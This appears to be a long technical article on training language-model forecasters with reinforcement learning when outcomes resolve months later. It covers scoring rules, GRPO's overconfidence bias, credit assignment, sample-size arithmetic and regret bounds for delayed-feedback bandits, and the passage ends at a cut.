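# Training AI forecasters when answers take months: reward delay, credit assignment and research judgment

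## What happens between a forecast and its reward?

A language model can forecast an election or a company's next product by looking up the news, reasoning about it in writing and giving a probability. Since 2025 several groups have used reinforcement learning to train models to do this better. The model attempts a task and receives a number for how well it did (the reward). Training then makes attempts like the well-rewarded ones more likely.

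The same approach had already worked well in mathematics and programming, where software can check an answer within seconds. With a forecast, the wait may be a day or several years. Levy (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, puts forecasting in a "gray zone of verifiability" because the question has no known answer when the model responds but will have one eventually.

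To see what the wait involves, suppose a research group publishes a new technique for training language models, called method M. A forecaster is asked, *Will method M, published today, be the default in three of five named training libraries within twelve months?* (A training library is a software package for training models, and its default is what users get if they choose nothing.) The question is usable because it specifies the libraries, the threshold and the deadline, so two people who check on the last day should agree on the answer.

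### One forecast, from question to update

The model starts with evidence, which must have been public on the day of the forecast. In early work, such as *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), the trainers put news headlines into the prompt and the model reasoned from those. More recent systems let the model do the searching, so the reward shapes how it searches as well as how it reasons. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model's search attempts fell from 3.8 to 2.25 per question over training, while its calibration (the match between its stated probabilities and how often events happen) improved by 30–40%.

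A *rollout* is one complete attempt at a question, including the searches, reasoning and final probability. On the question about method M, a rollout might read M's paper, go through the release notes of the five libraries, check how long earlier techniques took to become defaults, and end at 0.20. Another rollout on the same question could search elsewhere and end at 0.60, because the model picks its words partly at random. Researchers therefore describe the model as a *policy*, a rule that gives a probability to each possible output, and training changes those probabilities.

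*Resolution* is when the answer becomes known and a person or program records it. The *forecast horizon* is the calendar time from forecast to resolution. For method M, this is twelve months, unless the third library switches sooner and the question resolves yes early. *Reward delay* is the calendar time between the model's output and the reward used to train on that output.

The reward delay can be much shorter than the horizon. If the trainers ask about M today and wait, both are about a year. If they take a similar question from two years ago, show the model only evidence from that time, and look up the known answer, the horizon is still a year but the reward delay is a few minutes. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained this way on 5,120 questions with horizons from days to several weeks. A separate, frozen language model with access to later news determined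 what had happened, without seeing the forecasts.

*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains models on live questions. At 20:00 each day, the system takes 500 questions whose answers should appear the next day. The model makes four rollouts per question, each with at least one web search, and the system stores them. At 20:30 the following evening, the system looks up the answers, attaches a reward to each stored rollout and updates the model. Over eight days, three small open models generally became more accurate and better calibrated.

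The loop works with a delay of one day. Even then, over five days of observation, an average of 35.65% of the questions had no retrievable answer at the set time, because a source was slow to publish or an event had been rescheduled. The system discarded those questions. Han and colleagues call this wasteful and name longer delays as an open problem.

### Scoring a probability

A forecast of 0.20 for method M is neither right nor wrong when the year is up, so the trainers need a rule that turns a probability and an outcome into a number. Write *p* for the forecast and *y* for the outcome, coded 1 for yes and 0 for no. The two usual choices are

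$$\text{Brier score} = (p - y)^2 \qquad\qquad \text{log score} = y\log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)$$

Trainers use the negative of the Brier score as the reward because a lower Brier score is better. A forecaster who always answers 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25. For the log score, higher is better.

Both are *proper scoring rules*: a forecaster does best in expectation by reporting the true probability. For the Brier score the proof takes two lines. If the event has probability *q* and the forecaster reports *p*, the expected score is

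$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

Only the first term on the right depends on *p*, and it reaches its minimum of zero when *p* = *q*.

If the trainers scored the distance between forecast and outcome, |*p* − *y*|, the model would learn to exaggerate. For example, if M's real chance were 0.20, reporting 0 would give the best expected score.

The two proper rules differ mainly in how they penalize confident mistakes. If M does become the default, the Brier penalty barely rises, from 0.980 for a forecast of 1% to 0.998 for a forecast of 0.1%. The log penalty (with natural logarithms) rises from 4.6 to 6.9, and is infinite for a forecast of zero. Turtel and colleagues used the log score in *Future-as-Label* and kept every forecast between 0.001 and 0.999 for numerical stability.

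### Turning the score into an update

The trainers cannot differentiate through a web search or a year of decisions by library maintainers. *Policy gradient* methods avoid this problem because they use only the final reward, not a model of how the world produced it. Once the model has produced a rollout and the reward is known, the training program adjusts the model's parameters to make the words in a good rollout more likely and those in a bad one less likely. The size of the adjustment depends on the size of the reward.

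But good compared with what? A Brier score of 0.20 is poor on an easy question and respectable on a hard one. *GRPO* (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced for mathematics problems, answers this by comparing several rollouts on the same question. Each rollout's *advantage* is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation:

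$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

GRPO reinforces rollouts that score above the average and suppresses those that score below it. In Levy's example, a model produces 31 wrong solutions and one right one to a hard mathematics problem, and the update strongly reinforces the reasoning in the right one. GRPO also limits how much a single batch can change the model. In the 2025 experiments of Turtel and colleagues, the update stopped raising a word's probability once it was 20% higher than under the model that wrote it, and stopped lowering it once it was 20% lower.

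Here are four invented rollouts on method M, scored with the negative Brier score.

| Forecast | Reward if no | Advantage if no | Reward if yes | Advantage if yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −0.01 | +0.90 | −0.81 | −1.24 |
| 0.20 | −0.04 | +0.68 | −0.64 | −0.54 |
| 0.35 | −0.12 | +0.08 | −0.42 | +0.35 |
| 0.60 | −0.36 | −1.65 | −0.16 | +1.43 |

Suppose M's true probability was 0.20. Whether or not M happens, a forecast of 0.20 does not get the strongest reinforcement, because a single outcome is noisy evidence of a probability. A proper scoring rule only guarantees that 0.20 scores best on average.

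GRPO's formula favors the overconfident forecast even on average. Weighting the two advantage columns by 0.8 and 0.2 gives the overconfident forecast of 0.10 an average of 0.47, compared with 0.43 for the correct forecast. This happens because dividing by the standard deviation shrinks the heavy penalties that a confident forecaster receives when the unlikely outcome occurs. Without that division, the correct forecast again has the higher average, 0.048 compared with 0.038.

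Turtel and colleagues ran into this in practice in 2025. With standard GRPO and no safeguards, 39.3% of their model's forecasts fell below 10% or above 90%, many of them at exactly 0 or 1. Without dividing by the standard deviation, the share was 7.9%, although that model sometimes produced gibberish or switched between English and Chinese. In *Future-as-Label*, they subtract the average reward but don't divide.

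### Three problems that go by the name of delay

People who say that delay makes forecasting hard to train may mean any of three difficulties, and fixing one can leave the others unchanged or make them worse.

The most obvious problem is that the reward is late. The trainers can't learn anything from the forecast on M for up to a year after it is made. A model that misjudges how software libraries adopt new methods could repeat the mistake on hundreds of similar questions before the first one resolves.

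*Credit assignment* means working out which earlier decisions, searches or reasoning steps deserve credit or blame for an outcome. A rollout may run to thousands of words but gets a single reward. Suppose that in the rollout that ended at 0.10, the model misread one library's release notes but made excellent use of the history of earlier methods. If M fails to catch on, GRPO reinforces the misreading along with the use of history, because it applies the same advantage to every word the model wrote, though not to text returned by searches. This difficulty does not depend on how long the answer takes, and also arises with mathematics problems that can be checked instantly.

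Both the model and the world can change during the wait. If training has continued on other questions, the model that receives the reward is no longer the one that made the forecast, and the stored rollout may contain reasoning that the current model would never produce. The libraries may also have merged, or their maintainers may have become more cautious about defaults, in which case the reward trains the model on how adoption worked last year. Freezing the model for the whole twelve months would not prevent this second problem.

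Training on questions that have already resolved removes the reward delay but doesn't help with credit assignment. FutureWorld stores rollouts until the answer arrives, which makes it possible to use a late reward, but the longer the wait, the more the model and the world can change in the meantime.

### A long wait is different from a long chain of actions

A model forecasting on method M works for perhaps ten minutes and then does nothing about M for a year. The wait adds no decisions to sort through, so credit assignment on a one-year question is no harder than on a one-day question with a rollout of the same length. Textbook examples of delayed reward differ because they tend to involve many actions before the outcome is known. A chess player makes forty moves before learning who won, and any of them may have decided the game.

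An agent that instead spends the year running a research project on M makes thousands of choices, each of which alters what it can do afterwards. The reward delay at the start is still twelve months, but the credit assignment problem is much larger.

Forecasting also has the advantage that one resolution can score any number of forecasts, because a forecast does not normally affect the outcome (unless the maintainers read it and act on it). *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has a model forecast the same event on several dates before it resolves, then scores each forecast against the eventual answer. By contrast, an agent whose project takes a year would have to run four projects to compare four approaches.

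### Research judgment, and why anyone would train it on forecasts

*Research judgment*, which researchers often call taste, is the ability to choose questions, methods and experiments that will prove worth pursuing. *IdeaTaste* (2026) describes it as judging what to read, which problems to pursue and which methods to try, while Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, narrows it to knowing which experiments are worth running before their results are in. Companies do not seem to have handed this work to AI agents yet. Kanke cites a 2026 risk assessment by the evaluation organisation METR, which found no evidence that any of four leading AI companies relied on agents to set research agendas or make budget decisions.

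People also learn research judgment slowly. Olah (2021) points out in *Research Taste Exercises* that testing a research idea often takes months, so a researcher gets only a few pieces of feedback a year. One exercise he suggests is to watch when other people try ideas you have had and compare the results with what you expected. This lets a researcher make forecasts that resolve late without having to run the experiments.

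Experts could train a model in research judgment by rating its choices, but they disagree a good deal. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked AI safety researchers to compare research proposals and estimated their agreement at 53% before discussion. Discussion and a filter for strong confidence together raised it to 68%.

Even if reviewers agreed, they could still be wrong. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) list steering a body of research as a task that lacks clear criteria and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. They argue that if a model is trained on human approval of such work, the remaining errors will be the ones reviewers tend to miss.

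Predictions that resolve later are attractive mainly because their outcomes, such as an experimental result or an adoption count, do not depend on whether a reviewer liked the reasoning. Bowkis and colleagues discuss training models to predict experimental results as an easier task, where the skills learned might carry over to judgments that people cannot check.

*TasteVal* (2026) points out that an agent doesn't need to run experiments whose results it can already predict, so it can spend its computing budget on uncertain ones. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) makes a similar case for whole ideas: many promising ones fail when implemented, so starting with those more likely to work saves labour and computing power.

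The skill may not carry over. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) treats forecasting outcomes and choosing a project's next direction as adjacent but different tasks. Bowkis and colleagues add that if nobody can evaluate the real task, nobody can directly measure whether practice on the easier one helped. For example, a model might forecast Method M's adoption very well by noticing that M's authors also maintain two of the five libraries, without being able to judge whether M was worth inventing.

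## How much does one late outcome teach?

After a year, the question about method M resolves to yes or no. A yes/no answer carries at most one *bit* of information on average, and only if both answers were equally likely beforehand. If the chance of a yes was 70%, the answer carries 0.88 bits on average. If it was 5%, the answer carries only 0.29, because "no" was already nearly certain.

Most of that information is about M. The trainers want to know whether one way of forecasting is better than another, and the answer provides much less information about that. If the true probability is 0.7, one outcome gives, on average, about 0.03 bits of evidence for a forecast of 0.7 over one of 0.6.

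### Telling a forecast of 0.7 from a forecast of 0.6

Suppose that 70% of the events in some class happen. One forecaster always answers 0.7 and another always answers 0.6. Their Brier scores on a single question are

| Outcome | Chance | Score for 0.7 | Score for 0.6 | Lead of 0.7 over 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.16 | +0.07 |
| No | 0.3 | 0.49 | 0.36 | −0.13 |

The correct forecaster's average lead is 0.7 × 0.07 − 0.3 × 0.13 = 0.01. The two possible leads are 0.20 apart, so the standard deviation is 0.20 × √(0.7 × 0.3), or about 0.092. The noise on one question is therefore nine times the signal. Averaging over *n* independent questions shrinks the noise by √*n*, and the lead reaches two standard errors when

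$$0.01 = \frac{2 \times 0.0917}{\sqrt{n}} \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \approx 336$$

After 336 questions, the correct forecaster has about a 98% chance of being ahead, but its lead will reach two standard errors only about half the time. A trainer who requires a lead that large would need around 680 questions to see it 80% of the time.

If the true probability is *q* and the worse forecaster is off by δ, the same calculation gives *n* = 16*q*(1 − *q*)/δ². When *q* is 0.7, an error of 0.2 takes 84 questions to detect and an error of 0.05 takes 1,344.

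Real comparisons are noisier, because two models disagree a lot on some questions and hardly at all on others. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) compared trained and untrained versions of the open model GPT-OSS-120B on 965 questions. The best version improved the Brier score by 0.021, with a 95% interval of about ±0.01. With that much noise, a true gap of 0.01 would be barely detectable with all 965 questions.

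### One score for a thousand tokens

In the same study, the model trained on the Brier score wrote an average of 1,089 tokens (words or parts of words) per rollout. The outcome provides at most one bit of information for learning about all of them. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) describes the whole response as a single action because GRPO gives every token the same advantage. The updates from irrelevant tokens cancel out only over many questions.

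A habit that helps only occasionally therefore takes many more questions to learn. Suppose that checking release notes improves a forecast from 0.6 to 0.7 on one question in ten and makes no difference to the rest. The trainers would need about 3,360 questions to get 336 on which the habit matters. In practice they would need more, because rollouts with and without the habit will also differ in other ways.

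Some credit does reach the earlier steps. In the AlphaBet experiments, where the model could make up to 200 tool calls per forecast, Ye and colleagues tested searching and forecasting separately. They saved the articles that the trained and untrained models had found, then asked several models to forecast from each set without searching. When the trained and untrained models read the same articles, the trained one scored about 0.06 better. When the same model read both sets, it scored 0.011 to 0.016 better with the articles the trained model had found.

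Most of the measured improvement was therefore in turning evidence into a probability, the step closest to the reward. This could be because credit assignment was weak, or because the model already searched fairly well before training.

One version of AlphaBet kept a notebook from one forecast date to the next. Training rewarded each date separately, so the model got no credit for a note that helped it a week later. The notebook version scored 0.630, compared with 0.626 without the notebook. Ye and colleagues suspect the missing credit explains the result, though a gap that small could easily be chance.

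### Why more rollouts do not add outcomes

Trainers can't make an outcome arrive sooner, but they can sample as many rollouts as their compute allows. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel and colleagues claim that comparing rollouts made from the same information "reduces variance from outcome noise". How much of that noise does the comparison remove?

Let *p*ᵢ be the forecast in rollout *i*, *p̄* the group's average forecast, *q* the true probability and *y* the outcome. With the negative Brier score as the reward, and without dividing by the standard deviation, the advantage of rollout *i* is

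$$A_i = \underbrace{\text{mean}_j\,(p_j-q)^2 - (p_i-q)^2}_{\text{signal}} \;+\; \underbrace{2\,(y-q)\,(p_i-\bar p)}_{\text{luck}}$$

The signal is positive for rollouts that are closer to the truth than the group usually is. The luck term averages to zero over many questions, but on any one question it favors high forecasts if the answer is yes and low forecasts if the answer is no. Every rollout on a question shares the same *y*, so sampling a thousand of them estimates *p̄* precisely but doesn't change *y* − *q*.

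Subtracting the group's average removes the fall in reward that all rollouts share when the outcome is a surprise. To see how much this helps, consider a model that answers 0.7 or 0.6 with equal chance when the true probability is 0.7. Let *D* be the lead from the earlier table (+0.07 or −0.13) and *f* the share of rollouts in the group that answered 0.7. With the average subtracted, the update pushes the model towards 0.7 by an amount proportional to *D* × *f*(1 − *f*). The next table gives the approximate number of questions needed before the average push towards 0.7 is two standard errors above zero.

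| Rollouts per question | Using the raw reward | Subtracting the group's average |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5,546 | 676 |
| 4 | 2,941 | 393 |
| 16 | 987 | 339 |
| Unlimited | 336 | 336 |

So the claim in *Future-as-Label* is well supported. With four rollouts per question, as in the paper, subtracting the average cuts the requirement in this example from 2,941 questions to 393. But the noise this removes comes from sampling only a few rollouts. The noise from the outcome itself remains, so the requirement can't fall below 336 in either column, the same number as before. Going from 4 rollouts to 16 quadruples the computation and saves 54 questions, and going from 16 to a million saves about three more.

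Ye and colleagues prove a more general result for GRPO with its usual division by the standard deviation. As the number of rollouts grows, the update converges to a value that still depends on which outcome occurred. They also show that subtracting the average doesn't change the direction of the expected update.

Trainers can use fewer questions only if the target is less noisy. If they could replace the outcome with an estimate that was right on average and typically off by 0.1, as a good later forecast might be, 16 questions would be enough.

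### What dividing by the standard deviation does

The four invented rollouts on method M showed that GRPO's usual division favors overconfidence. The effect is clearest when a group contains only two different forecasts, because the division then discards the size of *D* and leaves only which forecast scored better. If the true probability is 0.7 and the rollouts answer either 0.7 or 0.9, the forecast of 0.9 scores better seven times in ten, so GRPO moves the model towards it, even though its average Brier score is worse (0.25 against 0.21).

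Bereket and Leskovec tested this in a simulation with 20 categories of question, each with a known probability. Standard GRPO drove the forecasts to 0.01 or 0.99, the lowest and highest values allowed. The expected calibration error, the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, was 0.239 with standard GRPO and 0.002 without the division. When they trained a small language model to predict the results of gene-editing experiments, the error was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it.

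Accuracy hardly differed in either case, since a forecast of 0.99 and a forecast of 0.7 both count as "yes". A trainer who watched only accuracy would miss the problem. Ye and colleagues found the same pattern in news forecasting, where dropping the division improved the final Brier score from 0.763 to 0.673. (Their questions often have several possible answers and their version of the score runs from 0 to 2, so these figures aren't comparable with the others here.)

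### A training run on Polymarket questions

The 2025 experiments of Turtel and colleagues illustrate these problems. They collected 10,000 yes/no questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet on events, and picked a random date in each question's lifetime as the forecast date. They gave a 14-billion-parameter model news headlines from before that date. A second set of runs added roughly 100,000 software-generated questions.

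They compared four training methods:

- standard GRPO, with four rollouts per question
- GRPO without the division by the standard deviation
- ReMax, which subtracts a learned estimate of the reward instead of the group's average
- direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers.

The first three saw each question once, in date order. Turtel and colleagues report that repeated passes caused severe overfitting because the model began to memorize the answers. This limits how much a model can learn by reusing scarce outcomes, although Bereket and Leskovec made 16 passes through their gene data and their model remained well calibrated on genes it had not seen.

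The test used 1,265 questions, all with forecast dates after the last training question had resolved. Another model checked the headlines for leaked answers.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| ReMax, 10,000 questions | 0.199 | 0.067 |
| ReMax, about 100,000 questions, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| GRPO without division, about 100,000 questions | 0.192 | 0.054 |
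| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

ReMax was the best of the four methods on the smaller dataset. Training with it on about ten times as many questions improved the score by only 0.009, and some of that may be due to combining seven forecasts. A model may also learn less from generated questions than from real ones. Still, the formula for *n* predicts slow progress after the first large errors are gone.

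The comparison with o1, a leading model at the time, also shows that a test of this size is still noisy. The combined ReMax forecasts beat o1 by 0.011 and GRPO without the division beat it by 0.010, but only the first difference was statistically significant at the 5% level. Both did far worse than the market.

Removing the division had made extreme forecasts less common but caused occasional gibberish. For the larger runs, Turtel and colleagues added penalties for nonsense, stray foreign-language text and answers without an explanation. With these penalties, 13.1% of forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, a third of the share under GRPO without them. Broken sentences became rarer but still occurred.

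### Brier or log score as the reward

Turtel and colleagues rewarded the model with the negative Brier score. They note that the Brier score can't exceed 1, which limits how much a single reward can vary and makes it safer to drop the division by the standard deviation.

The choice between the Brier and log scores hardly matters for middling forecasts. Telling 0.7 from 0.6 takes about 351 questions under the log score and 336 under the Brier score. The scores differ much more when an unlikely event happens. If one rollout gave the event a probability of 0.001 and another gave it 0.05, the gap between their rewards is 0.096 under the Brier score, about 1.4 times the gap between 0.7 and 0.6 when the answer is yes. Under the log score the gap is 3.9, about 25 times the gap between 0.7 and 0.6 under that score, so one such event can dominate a batch of ordinary questions.

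The log score's severe penalty is also the argument for using it, since saying 0.001 when the true probability is 0.05 is a serious mistake. Limiting the penalty is a compromise, and Ye and colleagues prove that it has a small drawback. With their floor of 0.001, a forecaster who believes an event has a 1 in 2,000 chance scores better by reporting zero than by reporting that belief.

There is little evidence that Brier rewards train more steadily than log rewards, and neither has a clear lead once the log penalty is limited. Turtel and colleagues limited it by keeping forecasts between 0.001 and 0.999, and repeated the Brier and log runs three times each. The log-trained models had an average Brier score of 0.1651 and the Brier-trained models 0.1662. Scores varied slightly more between the Brier runs, from 0.1635 to 0.1682, than between the log runs. Ye and colleagues' results lean toward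 the Brier reward, with final scores of 0.673 for Brier and 0.687 for log.

### What a few thousand outcomes can teach

Training works even though each outcome carries so little information, because many questions expose the same mistake. A model that overestimates the chance of dramatic news will do so on elections, mergers and ceasefires, so every resolution helps to correct the error.

Turtel and colleagues estimated how much of the improvement came from correcting such general bias, from reducing random variation, and from forecasts carrying more real information about the outcomes. They express each part as a percentage of the untrained model's Brier score. For the log-trained model, correcting bias contributed 6.1%, reducing random variation 2.6% and adding information 1.3%. For the Brier-trained model, the figures were 5.8%, 0.4% and 3.7%.

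Only 27% of the training questions had resolved yes, and the trained models gave low probabilities much more often than the untrained one. A model can learn to do that without understanding any of the subjects. Information, which would include knowing what makes a technique like M catch on, improved less.

Trainers can also get more out of the same outcomes by varying the evidence. Ye and colleagues trained one model on a single forecast date for each of 1,028 events, and another on several dates for the same events. The second model scored 0.626 against the first's 0.668 (lower is better), and its advantage was largest for forecasts made more than two weeks ahead. The extra dates added no outcomes, but the model learned from them how much weight to give weaker evidence when an event is further off.

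### When one event decides many questions

The figure of 336 assumes independent questions. Long questions about the same field are rarely independent, because a single development can decide many of them. If a new kind of chip makes a whole family of training techniques obsolete, every open question about whether those techniques will catch on resolves no. Statisticians describe the loss with an *effective sample size*. If any two outcomes have correlation ρ, then *n* questions are worth

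$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. However large *n* becomes, this never exceeds 1/ρ. A correlation of just 0.003 caps the effective number at 333, so no quantity of such questions would separate 0.7 from 0.6 by two standard errors.

Long horizons make this worse because twelve-month questions asked in the same month cover almost the same period, and anything that happens in it can affect them all. By comparison, one-day questions asked every day for a year cover 365 separate periods.

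The same problem affects tests of forecasting skill. Ye and colleagues calculated their error margins from 230 events rather than the 797 forecasts about them, because forecasts about the same event share an outcome. This method doesn't account for shocks that affect several events at once.

Suppose library maintainers are adventurous in half of years and cautious in the other half. In adventurous years 90% of questions like the one about M resolve yes, and in cautious years 50% do. A forecaster who can't tell which kind of year is coming should forecast 70%. The correlation between outcomes in the same year is 0.19, so 336 questions covering that year give about as much information as five independent ones.

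If that year is a cautious one, the forecast of 0.6 will beat the correct forecast of 0.7 by an average of 0.03. A trainer who treated the questions as independent would put the wrong forecast's lead at more than five standard errors. Over many years the correct forecast leads by an average of 0.01, but its yearly lead varies between +0.05 and −0.03. That lead would take 64 years of outcomes to reach two standard errors, no matter how many questions the trainers asked each year.

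## What does waiting cost a learner?

While a learner waits for answers, it keeps making the mistakes that those answers would correct. Researchers in online learning, the mathematics of making decisions in sequence, have worked out how much these mistakes hurt its performance. The effect can be small if the world stays the same during the wait, and very large if it changes.

### Regret and the bandit problem

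In a *bandit problem*, named after slot machines, a learner picks one of *K* options in each of *T* rounds. It sees the reward of the option it picked and learns nothing about the others. Its *regret* is the total reward of the best single option in hindsight, minus the total it actually collected:

$$R_T = \max_a \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(a) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(a_t)$$

Here *a*ₜ is the option picked in round *t*. In the earlier example, where 70% of events happen, a learner that always answers 0.6 instead of 0.7 loses an average of 0.01 in Brier score per question. After 1,000 questions, its regret is about 10. Once it switches to 0.7, its regret stops growing. If regret keeps growing in proportion to *T*, the learner is still losing about as much per round as it did at the start.

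An agent that must choose one research project for the year faces a bandit problem. Forecasting is easier because the agent can score every possible forecast from one resolution, a setting theorists call *full information*.

With delay, the reward for a round arrives *d* rounds later. Because *d* counts rounds, it depends on how often the system forecasts as well as how long it waits. A system that waits a year for each reward has *d* = 365 if it makes one forecast a day and *d* = 182,500 if it makes 500.

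### Does delay add to regret or multiply it?

*Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) showed that delay adds to regret in *stochastic* problems and multiplies it in *adversarial* ones. In a stochastic problem, each option's rewards are independent draws from a fixed distribution. In an adversarial problem, the rewards can follow any sequence, including the worst one for the learner.

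For the stochastic case, they proved that

$$\text{regret with delay} \;\le\; \text{regret without delay} + \sum_a \Delta_a G_a$$

where Δₐ is how much worse option *a* is than the best option on average, and *G*ₐ is the largest number of answers about *a* that are outstanding at once (in expectation, if the delays are random).

Their proof takes any algorithm designed for immediate feedback and adds a queue of stored answers. When the algorithm selects option *a*, the queue supplies a stored answer about *a* if it has one. If not, the learner keeps picking *a* in the real world until one arrives. Because the draws are independent and the distribution is fixed, an old answer about *a* is as good as a new one, and the order of arrival makes no difference. The only waste is the extra picks made while waiting, which can't outnumber the outstanding answers.

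For example, a system that makes 500 forecasts a day and waits a year for each answer has at most 182,500 answers outstanding. If using its worse option adds 0.01 to its regret per question, the delay adds at most 1,825 in total, however long the system runs. Over ten years, that is at most 0.001 per forecast, the same as using the worse option for one of those years.

Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and colleagues (2025) tightened this result in *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback*. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the added loss is the number of outstanding answers times the *average* gap between the options and the best one. A learner would lose about this much by spreading its picks evenly until the first answers came in. With two options, the tighter result halves the figure of 1,825.

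In an adversarial problem the queue doesn't work, because an answer from last year may be useless for this year's decision. Joulani and colleagues instead run several copies of the algorithm. Each copy makes one decision and then sits idle until its answer arrives, so a delay of *d* rounds requires *d* + 1 copies. No copy ever experiences a delay, but each handles only *T*/(*d* + 1) of the rounds. If the original algorithm's regret grows as √*T*, the total is

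$$(d+1)\sqrt{\frac{T}{d+1}} = \sqrt{(d+1)\,T}$$

A forecaster that makes one prediction a day and waits a year for each outcome would need 366 copies of itself, each learning from about one outcome a year. Its regret would be about 19 times (√366) as large as without the delay.

With full information, no algorithm can improve on this rate in the worst case. An adversary can hold the rewards fixed for blocks of *d* + 1 rounds and change them between blocks, so the learner must choose all its actions in a block before it sees any result from it. For bandits, Joulani and colleagues did not know whether the multiplication could be avoided.

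Delay turned out to increase regret less than feared. *Delay and Cooperation in Nonstochastic Bandits* (Cesa-Bianchi, Gentile and colleagues, 2016) studies a single learner that updates whenever an answer arrives, and bounds how far its choices can drift in *d* rounds. With *K* options and a delay of *d* rounds, the learner's regret over *T* rounds grows as √((*K* + *d*)*T*), apart from logarithmic factors, and no algorithm can do much better. With ten options and a delay of 365 rounds, delay multiplies regret by about 6, compared with 19 under the earlier estimate.

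Schlisselberg and colleagues write the same rate as a sum, √(*KT*) + √*D*, where *D* is the total of all the delays. Delay then adds to regret in both kinds of problem, but the addition is fixed in the stochastic case and grows for as long as the learner runs in the adversarial case. Their algorithm comes close to the best rate in either case without needing advance information about which one applies. It starts by assuming the world is stable, occasionally retries options it has rejected, and switches to an adversarial method if their rewards change too much.

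Weather forecasters have tried methods like these on real delays. *Online Learning with Optimism and Delay* (Flaspohler, Orabona and colleagues, 2021) combined six models that predict temperature and precipitation in the western United States three to six weeks ahead. A new forecast was due about every two weeks, so two or three had been issued before the first could be scored. With a delay of three forecasts, four separate copies of the learner would have split the year's 26 outcomes, leaving six or seven for each.

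Flaspohler and colleagues used one learner and filled in the missing feedback with a guess, usually a repeat of the latest feedback. They prove that a good guess reduces the harm from delay, and that a bad guess leaves the worst-case rate unchanged. Over the ten years to 2020, their best method had a lower average error than any of the six models on three of four tasks, and a slightly higher error than the best model on the fourth. These results are encouraging for delays of two or three rounds, but they are weak evidence about delays of hundreds of rounds.

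### Throughput and latency

*Throughput* is how many outcomes arrive per day, and *latency* is how long each one takes to arrive. Suppose two systems each issue 500 questions a day, one with a delay of one day and the other with a delay of one year. After the first year, both receive 500 outcomes a day to train on.

The delay limits how often a system can learn from its own changes. With a one-day delay, it can make forecasts, see the results and revise itself 365 times a year, compared with once a year for a one-year delay. With the longer delay, trainers can still update the system every day once answers begin to arrive, but each answer concerns a forecast made a year earlier. If an update makes the model worse, they won't find out from outcomes until the following year.

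How much do the extra revisions help? In *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem*, Gao, Han and colleagues (2019) studied a stochastic learner that must divide its *T* rounds into *M* batches and sees results only at the end of each batch. Clinical trials work this way, because doctors treat a group of patients before they design the next trial. Ignoring constants, logarithms and the number of options, the best achievable worst-case regret grows as

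$$T^{\,1/(2-2^{1-M})}$$

For a million rounds this gives:

| Batches | Revisions between batches | Exponent of *T* | Size of the regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 1 | 2/3 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 2 | 4/7 | 2,683 |
| 4 | 3 | 8/15 | 1,585 |
| 5 | 4 | 16/31 | 1,250 |
| 1,000,000 | 999,999 | 1/2 | 1,000 |

One revision removes most of the regret, and revisions after the fourth help little. So in a stable world, a learner that revises itself a few times can do nearly as well as one that revises itself constantly.

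This result applies less well to slow forecasts, because the learner in it chooses the batch sizes. With two batches, the learner would use only about 10,000 of its million rounds for the first. A system that forecasts 500 questions a day and waits a year for answers makes 182,500 forecasts before it learns anything. Mistakes would be harmful if people were acting on these forecasts. If the forecasts are only for practice, the mistakes waste computing time, and the main loss is the year of waiting.

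A language model would also need more revisions than this table suggests, because GRPO makes small adjustments to what the model already does, while the learner in Gao and colleagues' proof can drop a bad option completely after one batch.

### When the world changes before the answer arrives

Suppose library maintainers' attitudes to new techniques change every year, and questions about adoption take a year to resolve. By the time this year's questions resolve, the maintainers' attitudes will have changed again.

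Vernade, György and Mann (2020) analyse this situation in *Non-Stationary Delayed Bandits with Intermediate Observations*. They measure regret against a learner that always knows the best option at the moment, because no single option stays best. If conditions change abruptly every *D* rounds and feedback also takes *D* rounds, every reward is obsolete on arrival. The learner loses about *D* after each change, and there are *T*/*D* changes, so

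$$D \times \frac{T}{D} = T$$

Its regret grows in proportion to *T*, and it never learns. Higher throughput doesn't help, since 50,000 obsolete answers a day are no more use than 500. (If old conditions came back, or the changes were gradual, past answers would keep some of their value.)

*Linear Bandits with Non-i.i.d. Noise* (2025) notes that the usual remedy for a changing world is to discard old data and learn from recent data. Delay makes this harder because recent forecasts don't have answers yet. If every answer takes a year, a trainer who keeps only the last six months of forecasts has no answers to learn from.

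Vernade and colleagues also give a lower bound for any learner that relies only on the delayed rewards. Its worst-case regret is at least about the regret of learning without delay, plus one full delay for each stable period.

### An early signal with a fixed meaning

Their remedy is to learn from something that happens straight away. In their example, a website recommends books. It is clear at once whether a customer downloads a book, but not until much later whether they read it. The chance of a download keeps changing as books go in and out of fashion, but Vernade and colleagues assume that the chance of a downloaded book being read stays the same.

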